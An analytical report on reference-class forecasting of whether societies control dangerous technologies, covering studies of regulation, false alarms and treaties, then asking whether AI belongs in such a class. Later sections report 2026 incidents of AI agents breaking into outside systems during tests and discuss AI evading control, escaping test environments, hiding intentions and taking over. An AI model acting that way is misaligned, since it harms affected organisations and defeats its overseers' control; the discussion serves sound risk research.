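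Climate change was a new kind of hazard with a slow onset. Its concentration is low by producer and medium by state. The hazard is confirmed, with serious realised severity and global to extreme potential severity. There has been no catastrophe so far, and it is too early to say whether control will be timely or eventual.

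## Lists built by a stated rule

The seven hazards from CFCs to climate change are the ones people tend to remember, so they may not be typical. A few research teams have instead written down a selection rule and used the cases it produced. They were studying regulation on two continents, false alarms, early action and treaties, but anyone counting controlled hazards will face the same problems.

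### A hundred risks drawn at random

By the early 2000s many commentators believed that Europe had become more cautious than the United States about new risks. Most of their evidence came from famous disputes, such as those over genetically modified food. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues wanted to check the claim on cases that nobody had picked by hand, so they needed a list of all the risks a government might regulate (*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, 2005). They couldn't find one, so they compiled their own from other people's lists.

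Researchers looked for every study of risk perception and every ranking of risks published in the United States or Europe since 1970, and found 403 lists with 11,992 entries. They dropped entries about other parts of the world, entries too vague to study, such as "lifestyle", and a few that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. Then they merged entries that meant the same thing, which left 2,878 risks, and drew 100 of these at random.

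Because of the merging, a risk that appeared on fifty lists had the same chance of selection, about 3.5%, as a risk on only one. Even if all seven of the usual candidates were among the 2,878, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 78% of the time.

For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, the team recorded +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the team could not tell which were stricter. Two authors independently scored every risk, rated their confidence, and resolved disagreements by discussion. The average score, weighted by confidence, was 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the change was equivalent to only three to six of the 100 risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European rules.

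| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards stricter European rules | 21 |
| Shift towards stricter American rules | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

The number of ties is partly an artefact, because the team scored 12 of the 33 as ties by default when it found no information about regulation on either side.

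These results contain almost no information about whether anyone managed the risks well, because the team compared Europe and the United States only with each other. A danger that both ignored for 35 years would have scored zero, and so would one that both controlled immediately. The team used the date a government enacted each rule and did not check whether people obeyed it or whether it worked. They also didn't date the first warning about each risk, so nobody can calculate a response lag from their scores. For example, the United States cut the lead in petrol earlier than most of Europe, so it would count as more cautious for years on this scale, even though effective American control came six decades after Yandell Henderson's warning.

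The sample also has few hazards on the scale that matters for AI. The team classed only 2.2% of its list, about 63 risks, as "global", and the sample included one of them. Some very deadly risks, such as tobacco, were in other categories, but most risks on the list were much smaller. A forecaster could reuse the list but would need to draw a different sample.

### The dispute with David Vogel

The political scientist David Vogel had proposed that the two sides traded places around 1990. He developed the argument in his 2012 book, *The Politics of Precaution*, using cases from food safety, air pollution, chemicals and consumer products. He attributed the reversal to changes in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria governments used to judge policies.

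*Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) defended the random sample, in which only 5 of the 100 risks showed Vogel's full reversal. But Wiener and colleagues rarely disagreed with Vogel about individual cases. Both sides found Europe stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. The exception was mad cow disease, where Wiener and colleagues counted strict American limits on blood donation and Vogel did not. Both sides therefore attributed their disagreement mainly to their choice of cases.

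According to Wiener and colleagues, Vogel replied that he had never meant to describe all risks. He wanted to explain how governments handle important health and safety risks caused by businesses, and he judged importance by cost, political salience or the size of the harm. This is reasonable to study, because a government that is strict about trivial risks and lax about deadly ones is not very cautious, and a simple average over risks would hide that.

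Political salience is a bad criterion for choosing cases. Hormone-treated beef became famous largely because Europe banned it and the United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. Choosing cases that became famous because regulations differed selects on the outcome, so the researcher will find large differences whether or not they are typical.

Wiener and colleagues tested part of Vogel's reply. At least 80 of their 100 risks came directly or indirectly from business, and all five reversals were among those 80, so counting only business risks raises the share of reversals from 5% to just 6%. They did not weight the sample by importance, but they noted that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution were arguably the most important risks in either book, and that the United States had been stricter than Europe on both since 1990. They also thought it very implausible that the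 few risks behind the net shift towards Europe were important enough to outweigh the rest.

That last argument is weaker than they suggest. Some hazards kill thousands of times more people than others, so a few could easily outweigh the other ninety-odd. A stronger objection is that Vogel could have listed all the important risks that businesses cause and sampled from them, but didn't. A forecaster who only cares about potentially catastrophic hazards is in Vogel's position, and can avoid his mistake by listing those hazards before choosing any.

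A journal invited several reviewers to compare Vogel's book with the one Wiener and his colleagues edited. According to Wiener and colleagues' summary of the reviews, Maria Weimer praised the sampling, while Susan Rose-Ackerman acknowledged the evidence but wanted both books to say more about whether the policies were any good. Adam Burgess and Bill Durodié thought the sampling team had lost sight of the overall picture by focusing on details. Burgess accepted that the team had better evidence but still leaned towards Vogel, whose story matched his sense of European attitudes. Jane Winn was also more drawn to Vogel's account, and conceded that her own view was impressionistic. Their reactions help explain why hand-picked cases remain popular, since a story in which Europe and America switched places is easier to remember than a table of six patterns.

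### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often claim that governments waste money and lives by regulating things that turn out to be harmless. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for examples, and found 88. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection, list all 88 and give a verdict on each.

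A case had to meet two conditions to count as a regulatory false alarm. First, the authorities suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count as action. Second, later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist. High confidence starts at 67% on the scale used, which comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

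| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | 36% |
| Real risk | 28 | 32% |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | 13% |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | 8% |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | 7% |
| False alarm | 4 | 5% |

The real risks on the list include damage to the ozone layer, global warming, asbestos in schools, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. So for four of the seven usual candidates, someone once dismissed at least part of the danger as a false alarm.

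The four cases that met both conditions were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a leaf disease to destroy much of the crop. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. In 1977 it required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that does not occur in people. And for about two decades the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to approve food irradiation. Only saccharin and food irradiation involved a suspect product or technology, since the other two scares were about diseases.

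The swine flu case shows that acting on a false alarm can be reasonable. Early in 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Experts advising President Gerald Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because vaccinated people were developing a rare nerve disease more often than others. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was far from obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

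The count of four cases out of 88 is low partly because the definition is strict. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism does not qualify because no government restricted the vaccine, although the scare led British parents to vaccinate fewer children. A count of false alarms in general would include it. If all 11 unregulated alarms were groundless, adding them would raise the count to 15, or 17% of the 88 cases. If half of the 32 undecided cases also turned out to be harmless, the count would rise to 31, or 35%.

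The false-alarm rate also depends on the denominator. The team reached a clear verdict of real or false in only 32 cases, and the 4 false alarms make up 12.5% of those. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might define or sort the cases differently. They were right not to count undecided cases as false alarms, because a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, but this choice puts the whole burden of proof on the critics.

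A more serious problem is that all 88 cases came from people complaining about overreaction, and most of the cases came from a few books and reports. The study therefore measures how often such complaints are right, which helps in judging the critics. To find out how often alarms are false, a researcher would have to start from a list of alarms. For example, biologists' early fears about recombinant DNA may well have been exaggerated, but they are not among the 88 cases.

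Hansen and Tickner go further and conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. That comparison requires a list of ignored warnings compiled in the same way, and neither of the agency's collections is such a list. The first volume, from 2001, contained only cases in which early warnings went unheeded. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and found none of them suitable. Most cases in the 2013 volume are also about ignored warnings. The success rate in the first volume is close to zero because the editors were looking for failures. The volume even includes CFCs as an example of delay, although governments controlled them before most of the expected harm occurred.

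### Six criteria and a single hazard

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) starts from an argument that work on AI safety has several features that successful efforts against other risks rarely had. That could be because efforts with those features usually fail, or because people seldom attempt them. To find out, AI Impacts looked for past efforts that met six criteria:

- The danger is unlike earlier problems.
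- Highly credentialed scientists are not very concerned about it.
- The prediction is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- The remedy is useful only against this danger.
- The people acting get one attempt, with little feedback on whether it is working.
- They start at least 15 years before they expect the danger to arrive.

All four examples on the page concern nuclear weapons. One is *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel describing atomic bombs. The other three are efforts by Leó Szilárd, the physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. He got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret in 1936, urged other physicists in 1939 and 1940 to withhold their results on fission, and in 1939 helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

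The search using the six criteria turned up only one hazard, nuclear weapons, and Szilárd was behind three of the four efforts to address it. Even these efforts don't clearly meet the criteria. Szilárd filed his patent 11 years before the first bomb and helped write the letter only 6 years before it, although he may have expected the weapons to take longer. Wells's novel is not really a remedy designed for one danger, and AI Impacts isn't sure that he was trying to reduce the danger at all.

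Strict criteria leave so few cases because their effects multiply. If each of six criteria admits a third of all candidates, independently of the others, one candidate in 729 meets all six. Of the 2,878 risks on the list that Hammitt and colleagues compiled, about four would remain. If each criterion admitted half of the candidates instead, about 45 would remain.

Some of the criteria also depend on how people respond to a warning. Scientists may be unconcerned when somebody first raises an alarm but persuaded five years later. As with novelty, the researcher should apply the criterion as of the earlier date. Otherwise the list will omit the efforts that convinced the experts, which are probably the ones most likely to have succeeded.

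AI Impacts did not score whether the efforts worked, and Szilárd's case shows how hard that would be. People had cited him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. Katja Grace set out to check that story in a study published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the institute's *New report* (2015) explains. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, she asked the historian how Szilárd's patent was supposed to help, since patents normally make inventions public. Keeping the patent secret avoided that problem, but AI Impacts thinks Szilárd may have wanted it mainly to speed up research in Britain. He also campaigned against publication and convinced many key scientists and journal editors, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results in 1939 anyway.

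The letter to Roosevelt is the hardest to score. If the hazard was a German bomb, the effort might count as a success because Germany never built one, or as a false alarm because Germany never came close. If the hazard was nuclear weapons in general, the letter made it worse, since it urged the United States to pursue them. The criteria determine which efforts to include, but a researcher must also state which harm each effort was meant to prevent before judging whether it worked.

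A single hazard can still be worth studying in detail. Ord (2022) recommends reading the history of the atomic bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller’s journey in a nearby land". Readers can learn from such an account where the dangers are, but not how often dangerous technologies are managed successfully.

### What happened when researchers counted treaties

Governments controlled CFCs through a treaty, and many people hope to control AI in the same way, so the general record of treaties is relevant. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects in numbers. According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier, about 82 of the studies gave enough detail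 for the team to pool their results, and the evidence covered 53 treaties.

Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* groups treaties into six policy areas. Only treaties on trade and finance were associated with the effects governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and the sea, and security were not. The paper also compares four design features and reports that only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to make a treaty more effective. The Montreal Protocol fits that finding because it restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty.

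The result is evidence against treating the Montreal Protocol as typical, but there are several reasons not to read it as a failure rate.

Countries choose which treaties to join. A government may sign because it already meets the terms, which makes the treaty look effective, or because it has a bad record and wants to look better, which makes the treaty look useless or worse. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) identifies the Convention on the Rights of the Child as the treaty linked to the most harmful effects. The convention may have backfired, but governments that join such a treaty may also start recording abuses they used to ignore.

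The usual way to measure a treaty's effect is to compare members with non-members, or members before and after they joined. This is difficult for the Montreal Protocol because every member of the United Nations has ratified it, leaving no outsiders today for comparison, and because it also changed what producers sold everywhere. The most successful treaties may therefore be among the hardest to evaluate this way.

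The treaties that researchers have evaluated are also a tiny share of the total. York University puts the number of international treaties at over 250,000, so the 53 evaluated treaties are about 0.02% of them. *How environmental treaties contribute to global health governance* describes a dataset of 2,280 environmental treaties concluded up to 2017. Even if all 53 had been environmental, they would make up only 2% of that dataset. The 53 are also unrepresentative, because researchers tend to evaluate treaties that have good data or that people argue about.

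Finally, an average effect near zero doesn't show how many treaties worked. Ninety treaties with no effect and ten that solved their problems could produce much the same average as a hundred that each helped a little. A forecaster needs the number of successes to calculate a base rate, so they would have to examine the treaties individually.

Years before publishing its results, the team published a protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, which committed it to comparing treaties by policy area, strength of enforcement and quality of study design. This guarded against the common error of choosing comparisons after seeing which ones gave a striking answer. The protocol still left some room for choice. Its examples of policy areas included health, which is not one of the final six, and did not include shipping or security.

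### How to build a list of hazards

Together these studies suggest a procedure for estimating how often societies control dangerous technologies. The researcher should publish the inclusion criteria and the definition of success before looking at any outcomes. The criteria should also specify when two dangers count as one, so that nobody can change the success rate by splitting cases. Hammitt and colleagues, for example, treated nuclear power stations and accidents at them as a single risk but kept nuclear waste separate.

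The next step is to list every hazard that might qualify. Histories of famous disasters are a poor source, and so are lists of regulated products, which leave out dangers that governments never acted on. Old rankings of risk are better because people compiled them before knowing how the later cases would end. Records from laboratories, insurers and company archives could add hazards that firms abandoned early. The list will still miss warnings that nobody wrote down, but the researcher can describe the kinds of hazard it is likely to omit.

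A simple random sample from such a list would consist mostly of minor dangers. It makes more sense to first remove every hazard below the severity threshold, using estimates of potential severity made before anyone controlled the hazard, and then sample from the rest. If only fifty hazards remain, the researcher can study all of them.

As far as possible, scorers should not know the thesis being tested. One group can judge severity and novelty from documents written at the time of the first warning, while another judges outcomes without seeing the first group's scores. Scorers will already know what happened to CFCs, but most hazards on a long list will be less familiar. Each case also needs at least two scorers. The two people who scored risks for Hammitt and colleagues, both co-authors of the study, differed by 0.10 on average, more than twice the final result of 0.04.

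The number of cases limits how precise the answer can be. If the true success rate is *p* and the researcher draws *n* independent cases from a large population, the measured rate will usually be within

2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the true one. For a true rate of one half, this margin is 10 percentage points with 100 cases, 18 with 30, and about 38 with 7. But more cases mean much more work. Compiling the list of 2,878 risks took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year, and sorting the list and scoring 100 risks took two more people another year, without any attempt to find out whether the rules had worked. For a later and more detailed study, some of the same researchers cut the sample to 30.

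## Whether AI can share a class with these hazards

A list of hazards chosen by a stated rule would show how often societies control hazards of a certain kind. That rate applies to AI only if AI is the same kind of hazard. A forecaster could check this by scoring AI on the same four criteria as CFCs, tobacco and the other hazards on the list, although some of AI's scores have to be forecasts.

### AI on the same four scales

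The mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 article in *Science* is a good candidate for the first credible warning about AI. He argued that a fast machine with a badly specified goal might do irreversible damage before its owners could step in. Nobody was making such machines in 1960, so the count of producers has to start later, as it did for nuclear weapons. The early date also makes the 60-year limit on response useless for AI, which would already have failed that test even though most of those years passed before anyone could build a system worth controlling.

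A handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. Two firms with 30% of a market each are enough to bring the Herfindahl index to 1,800, so the frontier is almost certainly highly concentrated. But the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a few months behind. Stopping the leading companies would therefore delay equally capable models by only months unless a regulator also stopped the makers of open models, many of them Chinese. And a company that has published a model can't recall the copies, whereas DuPont could close its plants. So concentration is low except for harm that only the newest models can do.

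Wide use of AI began around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but no large-scale harm is visible yet, so nobody can measure how quickly such harm sets in. Forecasters look at how fast capabilities are growing instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute were close to four months. In a year, the length grows 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and about 3-fold if it doubles every seven months. By May METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure the newest models reliably.

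Even if we knew the exact growth rate, we wouldn't know how quickly harm would begin, because AI does harm only where people use it. People who see AI as a normal technology expect cautious institutions to take decades to adopt it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the speed of adoption will depend on the most aggressive users. Its example is Grok, the chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. The company briefly took it down, but millions of people went on using it to check facts after it came back.

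Large-scale harm before 2033 would count as fast onset. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all mental work by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. On that timeline, harm that required such systems would have a medium or slower onset, though the institute thinks the experts it surveyed are underestimating progress.

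Whether AI's dangers are new depends on which harm the forecaster means. Fraud and hacking had victims and laws against them long before AI, and AI mostly makes them cheaper to commit. Losing control of a machine that can plan around people is a new kind of danger, because nobody had documented a case and no agency in 1960 was responsible for preventing one.

Experts disagree most about severity. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe participants' written reasons in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Some thought AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who run them, or accidentally wipe out humanity while cooling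 the planet to make computers run faster. Others worried less because AI might look for resources in space.

With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, which is above the threshold of 10 million. AI would fall below the threshold only if the chance were under about 1 in 800. AI is in the extreme category under the rule of taking the highest estimate with serious expert support.

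That rule assumes a world where nobody reacts to the danger, and a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that such a world can be defined for AI. Climate policy can be separated fairly well from business as usual, but AI companies work on controlling their systems anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. The catalytic converter raised the same problem for leaded petrol. The consistent approach is to include commercially motivated safety work in the baseline, which lowers AI's potential severity by an unknown amount.

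Incidents in 2026 give some evidence of whether there will be warnings and how developers respond to them. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and announced a much broader pause in September after further incidents. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

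AI has produced visible warnings short of catastrophe, and developers have responded within weeks by pausing. But these pauses are voluntary, and the companies can end them, as Ethyl did when it resumed sales of its lead additive after suspending them in 1925. The biologists' pause before Asilomar led to lasting rules, but their field had little money at stake.

AI is a new kind of hazard if the danger is loss of control. Its onset could be fast or medium, and only a few producers make the most advanced systems. The potential harm is extreme, but the harm so far appears low. No catastrophe has occurred, and the hazard is unconfirmed at that scale. It is too early to say whether AI will be controlled in time or only eventually.

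### The case for having no class

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think extinction from AI is too unlike anything in the past for a reference class to give its probability. They accept that choosing a class always takes judgment, and that AI differs from other cases only by degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is accurate enough to sell policies. The chance of a country leaving the eurozone is harder to estimate, since the forecaster could use failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

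Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to wipe out humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones. No similar theory links small AI accidents to large ones.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* gives the general point some support by arguing that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer can check thousands of forecasts against what happened, but there is only one arrival of advanced AI to predict.

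A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to reliably show that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Someone who greatly exaggerates rare dangers can therefore have an excellent record. Underestimates are easier to catch, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

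If AI has no reference class, neither optimists nor pessimists can use a list of past hazards to estimate the odds of managing it. Gates's "we've done it before" relies on the same kind of inference as a pessimist's list of asbestos and tobacco. Narayanan and Kapoor allow qualitative lessons from the past, so an optimist could still study how the Montreal Protocol worked, but couldn't count it toward a success rate for AI.

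They are less even-handed about policy. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, and a reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They replied mostly that the burden of proof is on governments to justify limiting people's freedom. A reader could accept everything they say about probability and still support the restrictions by putting the burden on developers to show first that their products are safe.

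### Reference class tennis

In a 2012 exchange, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which gives advice and leaves the driving to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, replied that Google Maps and the review site Yelp are much more like each other than advanced AI is like either. He used the phrase "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side cites its favourite class to end the debate, as if no other outcome were possible.

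Yudkowsky proposed a test for when forecasters can rely on the outside view. If the new case differs from the past examples more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and shouldn't claim the outside view's authority. The experiments that support the outside view mostly involved people predicting familiar things, such as how late they would be with their Christmas shopping. For AI, Yudkowsky prefers to examine how a system works and what would happen if somebody built it.

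AI seems to pass his test easily on the four scales used here. If its onset is fast, it gets the same ratings as nuclear weapons, while asbestos and nuclear weapons share at most one rating, for producer concentration. AI is then more similar to nuclear weapons than many of the seven hazards are to each other.

But the scales leave out the difference that worries Yudkowsky most, which is that advanced AI might be able to work against the people controlling it. None of the seven past hazards could do that. CFCs, for example, could not look for gaps in the Montreal Protocol. The nearest precedent is a government hiding a weapons programme from inspectors, but in that case the opponent is human.

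James Franklin's rule, that a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it, can't settle whether this feature matters, because none of the seven hazards had it. People on either side need an argument about how AI would behave. Yudkowsky's critics fairly complain that if he can reject every class by pointing to the details, he can win the debate without answering their arguments.

### Whether an exemption can be tested

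The pseudonymous writer AgentMa (2026) develops this complaint in *But AI is Different*. When sceptics say that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, those who think AI is different reply that superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. If sceptics argue that a shortage of computing power will slow AI down, they reply that a smarter system would find a way round it. AgentMa calls the premise "self-sealing" because its defenders can always imagine a future system powerful enough to escape the comparison. That would explain how well-informed people can share the same facts and put the risk at anything from 1% to 50%.

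AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about the causes of well-documented events, such as the end of slavery, so predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone should be even harder.

This argument also counts against the sceptic. An account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent commented below *But AI is Different* that putting AI into a class is as poorly supported as taking it out. Another commenter pointed out that electricity and television never automated all mental work, but this is weak evidence about AI, which has a much clearer way of doing so. Exempting AI from a class can be reasonable if a mechanism supports the exemption.

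One of AgentMa's examples suggests that evidence can count for or against these claims. The May 2026 post says that current systems show no sign of improving themselves. In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading research tasks is far from runaway self-improvement. Still, if the share had stayed flat, sceptics would have had a stronger case.

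CFCs are an example of a good exemption from a base rate. In 1974, someone could have objected that no household spray had ever damaged the upper atmosphere. Molina and Rowland could have answered with a specific mechanism. It implied that the stratosphere would contain the gases and chlorine from them, and scientists later found both there.

A forecaster who exempts AI can do the same by writing down the feature that sets it apart, how it would defeat control, and what evidence would count against the claim. For example, the claim that capable systems will get round any safeguard implies that newer models will escape from test environments more often, even as developers strengthen those environments. If escapes became rarer over several generations of models, the claim would lose support. Its defenders might answer that the models had learned to behave well during tests. That could be true,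 but they should say in advance how they would tell a well-behaved model from one that is hiding its intentions, or AgentMa's complaint still applies.

### What combining many classes measures

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff took the opposite approach to Narayanan and Kapoor. He collected many classes that might include superhuman AI and estimated how often each led to extinction or something like it. The table shows his estimates for the first fifty years.

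| Class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that went extinct after a more capable one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Extinction from threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | near 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Extinction, extrapolated from AI accidents so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from known threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

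*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* combines reference classes in different ways to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2070, with results between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. It puts AI's expected share of control over resources that people now hold between 5% and 60%. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the paper, its author said that his final estimates were above these starting points.

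He gave the most weight to the class of species, but its average depends heavily on which species are included. About half of large animal species died out after humans arrived. If the class contains all eight great apes, the average falls to about 6%, because the other seven caused no known extinctions. If it contains all 450 primates, the average is 0.1%.

The estimate for inventions depends heavily on an assumption too. Freitas-Groff started from a standard prior that treats extinction and survival as equally likely, then updated it on *n* threatening inventions that killed nobody off. The resulting probability for the next one is

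1 / (2 + 2*n*).

Counting nine past inventions gives an estimated extinction risk of 5%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%. The record alone provides little evidence about the risk, because even if each invention had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving nine of them. Freitas-Groff suggests treating his result as an upper bound.

He also acknowledged that the class based on AI accidents is weak. He estimated that AI systems had killed people in a few dozen incidents at most, and more reasonably in fewer than ten. None of the distributions he used to extrapolate to 8 billion deaths fitted the data.

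None of these classes measures how well societies manage dangerous technology. Mammoths didn't design the humans who hunted them and had no way to regulate them. The species class shows what can happen to the weaker side when it has no control, so it is better evidence about how much harm AI could do than about the chance of controlling it. Freitas-Groff notes that the figure may be too high because people design AI. It may also be too low if absolute intelligence matters as well as the gap between the two sides.

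The class of inventions comes closer, but it mixes dangers that people controlled with dangers that never existed. Its only measure of success is human survival, which is an even weaker standard than the absence of a catastrophe so far.

Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not very damaging. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, and listing them side by side, as his table does well, shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. Anyone whose estimate is near the top of his range is relying mostly on what humans did to other animals, and can then defend that comparison directly.

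### What to do when the class is disputed

*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, also recommends using several models. It warns that a dozen AI researchers would suggest at least a dozen reference classes. Combining the classes guards against relying on one bad choice, but it can't correct an error they all share. For example, if none of the past hazards could resist control, averaging over them won't show what happens with a hazard that can.

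Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recommended in 2021 that forecasters stop saying "outside view." He had noticed people using the term for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, plain intuition and suspicion of anything that sounds weird. The shared label gave those methods the good reputation of reference classes. He wanted forecasters to name their method so that others could ask whether it suited the problem.

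His advice helps distinguish the kinds of argument in much of the debate about precedent. Gates's comparison of AI with cars and nuclear weapons is an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class held to lower standards. METR's doubling times are a trend, and relying on the tournament medians is deferring to experts. Reference class forecasting in the original sense would mean selecting hazards by a stated rule and calculating their success rate, which hardly anyone in the debate has done.

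Stuart Armstrong goes further in *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017). When people disagree about which reference class to use, he advises looking for an explanation of the pattern, with enough variables and data that the class no longer matters. His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Schools rewarded for test scores find ways to raise them without teaching children more. Once we understand why this happens, we can also see where the law fails. A central bank can target national output because no single shoe factory gains much by faking its own output.

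Past hazards suggest a partial explanation for why regulation is delayed. Companies that profited from leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes used their control of research to delay regulation, and GM lost interest in defending lead after it sold its share of Ethyl. Because this explanation depends on incentives and on who holds the evidence, it can apply to AI companies even if their product is otherwise unlike lead. If it is right, regulation should be delayed less where, for example, outsiders can test the models and publish what they find.

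Controlling a dangerous technology requires both finding a safeguard that works and getting it adopted. Past cases can inform a forecast of whether companies and governments will adopt a working safeguard, because the same kinds of institutions made those earlier decisions. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone will find a safeguard for a system that can plan against it. Armstrong would still allow one general use of history there, to correct for known human biases. Planners have usually been too optimistic about projects such as tram lines and kitchen renovations, and they may be too optimistic about AI safety research as well.

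## How the success rate moves with each choice

The table below lists the seven case records. Every success rate, estimate and interval after it is this report's own calculation from the table, not a published figure.

| Hazard | Potential severity | Realised severity | Novelty | Onset | Producer concentration | Confirmed | Timely control | Eventual control | No catastrophe so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
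| CFCs | serious to global | low to serious | new in kind | slow | medium | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Leaded petrol | global | global | partly new | slow | high | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Asbestos | serious to global | serious to global | familiar | slow | medium to high | yes | no | too early to say | yes |
| Tobacco | global to extreme | global | partly new | slow | low | yes | no | too early to say | yes |
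| Nuclear weapons | extreme | serious | new in kind | fast | high | yes | too early to say | too early to say | yes |
| Recombinant DNA | serious to global | low | new in kind | fast or slow | high | unconfirmed | yes, if real | yes, if real | yes |
| Climate change | global to extreme | serious | new in kind | slow | low to medium | yes | too early to say | too early to say | yes |

Calculating a rate requires a decision on three of the entries for timely control. Unless stated otherwise, nuclear weapons count as a success so far, recombinant DNA as a success, and climate change as a failure. An optimist who concedes that climate change is a failure would score them this way, and the first two scores are generous.

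### From a few cases to an estimate

Three successes in three cases give a raw rate of 100%, but it would be rash to conclude that failure is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this problem by assuming that, before any evidence comes in, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians call this assumption a uniform prior. After *s* successes in *n* cases, it gives the next case a probability of success of

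(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases it gives 50%, and as real cases accumulate it approaches the raw rate.

Laplace applied the rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that the probability is far greater for anyone who understands what makes it rise, because the rule uses only the count. The rule also leaves out what historians know about how DuPont or the tobacco companies behaved.

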